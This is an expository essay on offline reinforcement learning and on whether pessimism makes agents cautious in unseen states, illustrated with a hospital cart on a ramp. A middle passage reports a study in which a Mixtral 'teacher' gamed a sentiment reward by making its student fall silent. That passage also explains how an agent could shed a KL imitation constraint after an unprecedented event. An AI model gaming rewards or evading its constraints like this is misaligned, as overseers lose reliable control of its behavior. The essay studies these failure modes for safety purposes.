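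The standard guarantee for pessimism allows this outcome. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) derives it for a single decision in which the agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound $R^-(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best action and $R(a)$ is an action's true average reward, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

As in pessimistic value iteration, the agent loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. At $u$, the best action is stopping, and its lower bound of $-19$ is 21 below its true value. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of up to 21, and the cart loses 12. If the lower bound for stopping were 1, the loss could be at most 1, so the agent would not go on. The agent acts well at $u$ only if it has a tight lower bound for at least one good action, and subtracting the same amount from every estimate loosens every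 bound.

### When pessimism does choose the cautious action

Pessimism favors the cautious action when the actions differ in their worst plausible outcomes. Suppose the agent considers three models of the ramp. In model A, the ramp leads to a door. In model B, it is too steep for a moving cart. In model C, another cart runs into anything that stops on the ramp.

| Model | Probability | Stop | Go on |
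|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | −10 |
| C | 0.01 | −10 | 8 |

An agent that maximizes the average goes on, because going on averages 4.4 and stopping averages 1.7. An agent that maximizes the worst case over models A and B stops, because the worst case is 1 for stopping and $-10$ for going on. If it also considers model C, the worst case is $-10$ for both actions, so they tie.

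Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that works this way. It updates the probabilities of a large set of world models as it gains experience, takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. With $\beta = 0.7$, the cart would consider only model A and go on. With $\beta = 0.95$, it would consider A and B and stop. With $\beta = 0.995$, it would consider all three and no longer prefer to stop. More pessimism therefore helps only up to a point. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett that found that extreme worst-case learning does more harm than good.

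Their agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If even the best policy has a worst-case value of 0, all policies tie, and a separate rule lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. So a very low value can be a useful signal that the agent doesn't know what to do, but the action then comes from the mentor.

Stopping and going on also have to be compared at $u$. A return averaged over starting states ignores what the policy would do at a state it never visits, so if no model leads the policy to $u$, stopping there and going on there get the same score. The same holds for CQL. Kumar and colleagues prove that it maximizes a penalized return in the model built from the recorded transitions, and $u$ does not occur in that model. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this problem because it recomputes its policy at every step from its history so far. However, nobody can run that agent exactly, so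 any practical version would have to approximate it.

The worst case can also mean the largest regret, which is how far an action's return falls short of the best action's return in the same model. With models A and B, stopping has a regret of 6 if A is true, and going on has a regret of 11 if B is true. An agent that minimizes the largest regret would still stop if it had to pick one action. If it may randomize, it would send the cart down the ramp 35% of the time, which keeps its expected regret below 3.9 in both models. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an example with two actions where return and regret likewise favor different policies. Maximizing the worst-case return is more cautious here than minimizing the largest regret, but only because model C is absent.

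### Where the knowledge comes from

The agent needs a reason to exclude model C. The reason can come from data, if the recordings contain many stops in corridors and the models assume that stopping works similarly on a ramp, or from an engineer who knows that the brakes hold on any slope in the building. Either way, somebody has to assume something about $u$ that no recording from $u$ supports.

Planning methods that allow for errors in the transition probabilities (robust Markov decision processes) don't remove this need. Cohen and Hutter point out that much of this work assumes the probabilities are approximately known everywhere. An agent could know them that well only after observing the failures it should avoid.

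Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, import the knowledge in the form of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an existing controller that can supply an action in any state. Their method, ARMOR, compares policies by how much they improve on the reference in the worst model $M$ that fits the data:

$$\hat\pi = \operatorname*{argmax}_\pi \min_M \big[J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

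Suppose this criterion is applied to a cart that starts at $u$, with models A, B and C. If the reference stops, going on improves on it by 6 in A, $-11$ in B and 18 in C, so its worst case is $-11$. Stopping has a worst case of 0 because it matches the reference in every model, so the cart stops. This breaks the tie even though model C is still included. If the reference goes on, stopping has a worst case of $-18$ and going on has a worst case of 0, so the cart goes on.

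Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the effect with a row of five cells. The agent starts in the middle, the leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1, and the rightmost gives a reward of 1. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always moves right. ARMOR copies the reference on the right-hand side, because some model that fits the data has a large reward there. If the rightmost cell actually gave no reward, ARMOR would still move right and do worse than if it had gone left. ARMOR guarantees a policy no worse than the reference, whether or not the data cover the reference, so at unseen states the agent is about as cautious as the reference it was given.

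Without a reference of this kind, guarantees compare the agent only with policies that the data cover. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) introduces an algorithm that can compete with any such policy, but the data cover no policy for a cart that is already at $u$.

### Perhaps avoidance is enough

A defender of pessimism can reply that it was never meant to produce cautious actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theoretical results, describes the penalty as a way to avoid regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there might be high. If the agent never enters $u$, its choice there doesn't matter.

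This reply holds for an agent that can always stay inside the data, but fails if chance can put the agent in $u$. The ranking argument then also applies one step earlier. Suppose both routes from the junction have a wet patch, and each trip has a 1% chance of sliding into $u$ on its first step. Lowering the value of $u$ by 20 lowers the value of each route by $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 20 = 0.18$, so the cart chooses the same route and slides just as often. In 1,000 trips it crashes about ten times, and stopping would have prevented each crash.

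If only one route had a wet patch, the penalty could make the cart take the other route, provided their values differ by less than 0.18. If the cart still enters $u$, the outcome is as bad as it would be without the penalty.

Relying on avoidance also loses value when $u$ would have been useful. Suppose the known route is worth only 1. Entering $u$ and stopping there is truly worth 1.8, but after the blanket subtraction the cart will not enter. An agent with a lower bound of 1.2 on the value of stopping could safely enter, since $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, which is more than 1.

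### Perhaps the network carries the right ranking over

The example subtracts the same amount from both actions by construction. A real network shares its weights across states, so penalizing certain actions at recorded states could also lower their estimated values at $u$, and perhaps these are the dangerous actions.

The existing theorems don't show that conservative methods widen the gap between two actions at an unseen state. CQL's theorem covers the gap between actions only at recorded states. Chen and colleagues prove that CSVE widens the gap between the average value of the dataset's states and that of the penalized states, and the theorem in *Dealing with the Unknown* also compares states, not actions.

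Even if CQL's ranking carried over perfectly to $u$, it might be wrong there. CQL favors the actions the drivers took, and in ordinary corridors they rarely stopped. Suppose they went on in 99% of the recordings and stopped in 1%, and the penalized distribution gives each action equal probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the tabular solution raises the value of going on by 0.05 and lowers the value of stopping by 4.9. If the network applied the same changes at $u$, going on would be valued at 6.05 and stopping at $-3.9$, roughly doubling the gap in favor of going on and crashing. The ranking would help if the drivers had often stopped when the floor looked odd, but then the recordings would already contain the cautious behavior. Even a ranking that is correct at every recorded state can reverse further away, as in the example of the two crossing lines.

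*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) argues that CQL and a calibrated variant of it rank unseen actions badly because they treat all of them as equally worse than the recorded ones. Its method adds a loss that ranks actions explicitly. In successful attempts, the recorded action should have the highest value, followed by a slightly altered copy, a more heavily altered copy, and a random action. In failed attempts, the recorded action only has to rank above a random one.

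Choi and Xu tested RankQ on three simulated robot tasks. The agents started with a pretrained policy and 200 recorded attempts, then got a small amount of online practice. On two of the tasks, about 80% of the recorded attempts were failures. RankQ's success rate was on average 38.2 percentage points higher than the next best method's. This is good evidence that the order of the unseen actions matters, though the online practice also gave the agents a chance to correct wrong values.

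This ordering of actions doesn't solve the problem at $u$. It comes from a rule of thumb, that actions closer to a successful one are better, and Choi and Xu acknowledge that the rule may fail for individual actions. The rule also needs a recorded action to measure closeness from, and no action was recorded at $u$.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, instead update the values of unseen actions by smoothing them with the values of neighboring recorded actions. They prove that this approximates the true values inside the convex hull of the data (the set of all weighted averages of data points) and in a neighborhood around it. This is stronger than a lower bound because accurate values also rank actions correctly if the errors are smaller than the gaps between the actions' values. But the ramp lies well outside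 the hull of the recorded floors, so the result covers it only if the neighborhood is very wide.

### Perhaps imitation is cautious in itself

TD3+BC, IQL and BCQ all keep the policy near recorded behavior, but at $u$ the policy is only extrapolated from corridors, where the drivers kept driving. The agent therefore might not be careful at $u$, even though people who drive hospital carts mostly are.

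A stricter version would also penalize departures from an imitation policy $\beta$ at every state the agent visits. Developers of language models do something like this when they fine-tune a model with reinforcement learning. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

At a junction where the imitation policy goes straight 99.9% of the time, a policy that always does something else has a divergence of about 10 bits or more. At the unseen state $u$, there are no data on what a driver would do, so a well-calibrated imitation policy might give each action 50%. A policy that always goes on then has a divergence of 1 bit, the same as one that always stops. The penalty is therefore weakest in states with no data, and it doesn't favor the cautious action there.

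Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, for an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates. Each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until something happens that has never happened before, and from then on predicts reward-seeking actions. The recordings fit both equally well. The twin's program is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, so the twins together keep about a millionth of the total weight.

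An agent that switches to pursuing reward after the event therefore incurs a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues. Over 10,000 steps, this averages 0.002 bits per step. More recordings help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

They also ran an experiment in which one copy of the language model Mixtral played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, while a fixed budget limited its total divergence from the original model. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With 10 nats, it did so part of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the original model would produce about once in 22,000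 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. So the teacher could stay close to the original model while behaving very differently from the people that model imitates. A judge model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the original model's transcripts in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

The experiment only partly supports the argument. The teacher trained with a simulated student, so this was not offline reinforcement learning, and a silent student isn't a clear case of an unfamiliar state. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and its training are too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment does show that an imitator can allow simple behavior that its demonstrators would hardly ever show, and that training for reward will produce that behavior.

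Their proposed repair applies pessimism to the imitator's probabilities instead of to values. Each action gets the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose a driver at $u$ stops with probability 90% under one hypothesis and 20% under another. Stopping then gets 20%, going on gets 10%, and the agent asks for help in the remaining 70% of cases. With high probability, any policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real demonstrator. However, nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently.

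## What can make an agent act cautiously in an unseen state

No recording gives a cart on the ramp a reason to prefer braking to accelerating, so the reason has to come from a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, a person who answers when the cart asks, a pattern in the familiar data that also holds on the ramp, or what the cart observes once it is there. Researchers have tried all four, though mostly with agents that learned by trial and error. These agents face the same problem as an offline agent if their training never included the ramp.

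### Detecting an unfamiliar state and falling back

The simplest design leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a detector that scores how unfamiliar the current state looks. If the score passes a threshold, a fixed default action, such as braking, replaces the policy's action.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a switch for a program that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. Its learned policy, Pensieve, beat a simple rule called Buffer-Based when network conditions resembled those in training. When conditions differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the rule, sometimes by a wide margin. They therefore let the program fall back on Buffer-Based and compared three detectors:

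- One is a classifier that draws a boundary around the training examples and checks whether a window of recent network speeds falls outside it.
- Another trains five agents from different starting weights and measures how far their choices of action diverge.
- The last does the same with five value functions.

The two ensemble detectors can leave the policy in control in an unfamiliar state if all the networks agree there. This avoids needless switching, but the networks can all make the same mistake.

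In preliminary results, the switch preserved much of Pensieve's advantage in familiar conditions and limited the loss of performance in unfamiliar ones. The choice of detector greatly affected performance.

Buffer-Based was a good default because it had already worked well across a wide range of real networks. That knowledge came from outside Pensieve's training data. Braking is a good default for the cart if the brakes hold on every slope in the building, but it is a bad default when the cart is in an elevator doorway.

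### Thresholds and missed cases

Suppose the cart makes 10,000 decisions, 20 of them on an unfamiliar ramp. The penalty is 1 for each needless stop and 100 for each ramp the detector misses. The table compares three thresholds.

| Familiar states flagged | Ramps caught | Needless stops | Ramps missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 10 | 12 | 1,210 |
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 4 | 500 |
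| 10% | 95% | 998 | 1 | 1,098 |

The middle threshold gives the lowest total. If a missed ramp added 1,000, the totals would be 12,010, 4,100 and 1,998, and the most sensitive detector would have the lowest.

An engineer can measure the first column on held-out recordings, which shows how often the detector will raise false alarms. The second column requires data from ramps, which the dataset lacks, so the engineer can't measure how often the detector will miss. The totals also depend on how often carts end up on a ramp.

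Rotman and colleagues switch to the default only after several alarms in a row (three, for the novelty detector), so that one odd measurement doesn't trigger the switch. If alarms were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate at the middle threshold from 1% to one in a million. But the chance of an alarm at each of the first three steps on the ramp would be $0.8^3$, or 51%, and the cart would roll for two steps before braking. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so both probabilities would be higher.

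A threshold can't help if the score doesn't react to what has changed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in testing, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask for help, and a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, would then choose the action.

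The researchers first had the agent ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. They tried five measures of uncertainty and set the thresholds from training, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would flag 20% of training steps. That threshold also flagged about 20% of steps on the test levels, so overall the agent was no less sure with the coin in the wrong place than in the right one. It rarely asked when it met the coin, and most often asked after reaching the wall, when it had already made its mistake.

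Novelty detection on the game's images barely improved on this. Novelty detection on the agent's internal features did better, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments. Random asking clearly beat all five uncertainty measures, and Trinh and colleagues suspect it works because some of the help arrives early in the level.

To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two more policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. The one given the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4% against 6.1%), and mainly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, since an agent that always finds it at the right-hand end never needs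 to look for it. A cart's network could ignore the tilt sensor for the same reason, and a detector using that network's features would then miss the ramp at any threshold.

### Learning when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts, so the novice can also take control back. The score subtracts a penalty for using the expert, and the researchers averaged scores over penalties from low to high. The novice has no contact with the expert during training.

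They also offer a partial answer to the missing column in the table. They trained a deliberately weak novice on a few of the training tasks, had the real novice act as the expert, and tuned the handover rule on this pair. For the cart, that would mean training a second cart on only some of the corridors and checking whether the detector flags the others. Rules tuned this way gave the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. The method still needs a rough outside estimate of how badly the novice does on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak novice. A rule tuned on left-out corridors may also work poorly on a ramp.

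No single method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strong ones. Simple confidence scores clearly beat novelty detection in ten environments, whereas the best novelty detector had beaten them in CoinRun. Which signal works seems to depend on the task, and nobody can tell which from familiar data alone. In ten environments, a coordination policy trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the best practical method, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

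These scores are average returns minus fees, so they don't show whether the agent hands over control in the few states where acting alone would be disastrous. The experts were also programs already competent on the new tasks, so the knowledge the novice lacked was available by design.

A default can also be more specific than stopping. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a detector assigns an unfamiliar state to one of several known types of shift, and a small module trained for that type adds a correction to the ordinary action. An unforeseen type of shift would get either no correction or one meant for a different type.

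### Asking a mentor

The idealized agent of Cohen and Hutter, which chooses the best worst case over its most probable world models, needs no separate novelty score. Its mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses about how the mentor acts and updates them each time the mentor chooses for it. At every step it decides whether to ask:

1. It computes $Y$, the highest return that any policy is sure to reach in all of its most probable world models.
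2. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and computes $X$, the return if that mentor acted in that world.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z$ and defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$.

Returns lie between 0 and 1. If $Z$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with $Y = 0.3$ defers with probability 25% when $X = 0.8$ and 5% when $X = 0.4$. So the agent defers more often when the mentor might do much better than the agent's safe plan.

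Cohen and Hutter give a reason for leaving this decision to the agent rather than to a watching supervisor. A person may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, so it doesn't simply copy the mentor.

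The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$, imagine a twin of the true world model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can separate the twins, so the second keeps a fixed share of the first one's probability. If the agent's set of models includes the twin, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks something else or, if everything has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor. (Cohen and colleagues' later work on imitation relies on similar twins, which there let an agent get around its constraint. Here they protect, because the agent acts on the worst case among its models.)

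With $w_E$ for the twin's starting probability, the bound is:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of total probability that the agent's set of models must cover. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of one in a thousand and its twin with a thousandth of that. To push the risk below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, which raises the true model's probability. If that probability gets close to 1, the twin's gets close to one in a thousand, and a $\beta$ of 0.99999 is enough.

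A cart that somebody has pushed onto the ramp therefore calls for help instead of braking, because nobody has seen it accelerate or brake there. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twins for every available action, $Y$ is 0 and the mentor decides. If the mentor brakes and the cart then earns some reward, this refutes the twin that predicted no reward after braking, and the cart may brake by itself next time. But a still higher $\beta$ would include twins for narrower events, such as braking on the ramp for a second time, and the cart would keep asking for help.

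The theorem's strength is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. But it requires that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, that the mentor is always available to ask, and that the mentor doesn't cause the disaster. The results on performance and asking the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) limit how many questions the agent can ask a mentor. The agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. If that chance is 99.9% per round, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is only 37%. They show that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary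 online algorithm could learn, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can approach zero. Cohen and Hutter make the same kind of assumption when they require the mentor's policy to be among the agent's hypotheses.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows its usual algorithm if the state is close to earlier relevant questions, and otherwise asks a mentor. It never observes rewards, only the mentor's answers. The cart would ask on its first ramp, and on later ones only if they differed enough from ramps it had asked about. Someone still has to choose a distance measure that puts ramps far from corridors.

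### Learning caution from familiar data

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent can find the cautious action without anyone labeling it as safe. Their first task shows the agent a handwritten digit and offers eleven actions. Ten name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters.

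A single network trained to predict the rewards chose the eleventh action, asking for help, on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. If its predictions had reverted to their averages, as Kang and colleagues observed on other images, its estimate for each label would have been about 0.1, and it would have chosen to ask for help, which is worth 0.25. But only one of the ten label estimates has to exceed 0.25 for the network to choose a label instead.

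Their method trains 2,000 such networks from different starting weights. In each of 100 rounds, it draws 20 networks, finds the one under which the current policy earns least on the new pictures, and shifts the policy toward actions that do better under that network. A milder version uses several of the worst networks instead of one.

The reward for asking for help was the same for every digit, and training favors small weights, so each network learns to predict about 0.25 for that action whatever the picture. When shown a picture of a boot, the networks disagree about the values of the ten labels, and the lowest prediction for each label is below 0.25. The table shows how often the most cautious version asked for help.

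| New pictures | Policy computed for each picture separately | Policy computed for all pictures together |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |

When the policy has to cover 10,000 pictures at once, the worst-case network is the one that is worst on average across them, and it may be quite optimistic about a particular picture, such as one of a boot. Caution at a particular unseen state therefore depends on working out the worst case for that state. The letters on which the agent did not ask for help mostly looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". On new digits, it asked for help at most 2% of the time, and every version still identified 96 to 99% of them correctly.

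The second task has no help action. Naming the digit $a$ gives a reward of $a+1$ if correct and $-(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so 9 gives 10 or $-1.22$, while 0 gives 1 or $-0.22$. If all ten digits are equally likely, every action averages $-0.1$, and low numbers are better only in the worst case. On images of clothing, the most cautious versions consistently chose lower numbers than the others. In a third task, help was available only when a signal in the input indicated it. The cautious versions used help far more than the others when it was available and almost never when it wasn't.

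The last task is a small driving simulation in which the car earns a reward of 1 for each space it moves forward and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, the ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the reward networks had learned the penalty from obstacles in the ditches and also predicted it for obstacles on the road.

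The networks learned caution without being told which action was safe, but only because the familiar data contained something they could learn it from. In the first task, this was an action with a steady payoff. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, the networks had not yet learned that the payoff was steady, and the pessimistic version was no more cautious than the others. With 10% of the digits, the link between pessimism and caution was stronger than with the full set.

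If stopping had earned the same reward in every corridor, a similar method might make the cart stop on the ramp. The data don't rule out a world in which stopping is dangerous only on ramps, so the method relies on the networks' bias toward simple functions to do so. It also assumes that the agent knows what each action leads to in the new states and is uncertain only about rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it may well be false for a cart that has never braked on a slope. The method computes its policy after seeing the new states, so a frozen policy network couldn't use it without modification.

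### Adapting during the episode

Other methods train the agent to recover from artificially disturbed dataset states, which prepares it for the kinds of disturbance added during training. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the policy change its behavior as it observes the results of its actions.

Many environments can fit the same dataset. To maximize its average return over those environments, an agent generally has to take into account everything it has seen since the episode began. A policy that looks only at the current state can do much worse, however pessimistic it is. In one example, a room has four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. A fixed policy that misreads the picture pushes at the same locked door until time runs out, while an adaptive policy tries another door.

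Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and a policy that takes as an extra input a list of weights $b_k$, one for each value function. All the weights start out equal. After each step, APE-V reduces the weights of the value functions that predicted the step badly:

$$b_k \;\propto\; b_k \exp\Big(-\big(Q_k(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_k(s',a')\big)^2\Big)$$

Suppose two value functions both value stopping on the ramp at 2. One values going on at $-4$ and the other at 12. The average is 4, so the cart goes on. If their prediction errors for that step are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and going on is now worth $-2.1$. The cart stops. (In the real algorithm, the value functions also take the weights as input, so the numbers would shift.)

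The correction comes from taking one step down the ramp, so it helps only if the cart survives that step. Ghosh and colleagues also assume a survivable first step in their other example, where a driver tries a side street that might be a shortcut and turns back if the traffic is bad. APE-V also maximizes an average over value functions, so it will take a risky action first if the optimistic ones rate it highly enough.

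APE-V also needs at least one value function that is roughly right. In the room with the doors, it often succeeded when only one value function was right about the picture, while a pessimistic policy did poorly because a single wrong value function could rule out the right door. Pessimism clearly made the agent worse in an unfamiliar state there. But Ghosh and colleagues would expect no gain over the cautious route if the dataset contained no trips on side streets. A ramp that no driver ever used is closer to that case.

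APE-V solved 31% of new Procgen mazes after training on 200 mazes, against 23% for a pessimistic version. After 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a gap about as large as the reported margin of error. On D4RL's robot tasks the gains were "relatively minor", which the paper attributes to datasets that leave few distinct possibilities to choose between. All of these results measure success or return, and a wrong turn in a maze only wastes time.

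Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalized the idea in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to do so. They call for a policy that has a memory of what has happened, keeps some probability on promising untried actions, and corrects itself when one of them fails. They also include temporary updates to the policy at test time, such as the corrections that Park and colleagues tried.

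Ni and colleagues write that adaptability "does not conflict with safety", because an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse. They are right that a policy can be both, but keeping some probability on untried actions is dangerous in states where a mistake is final. A cart that accelerates with a probability of 2% at each of 100 steps on ramps has an 87% chance of accelerating at least once. Risk aversion would reduce that chance, but, as before, the cart would need some reason to believe that stopping is safer.
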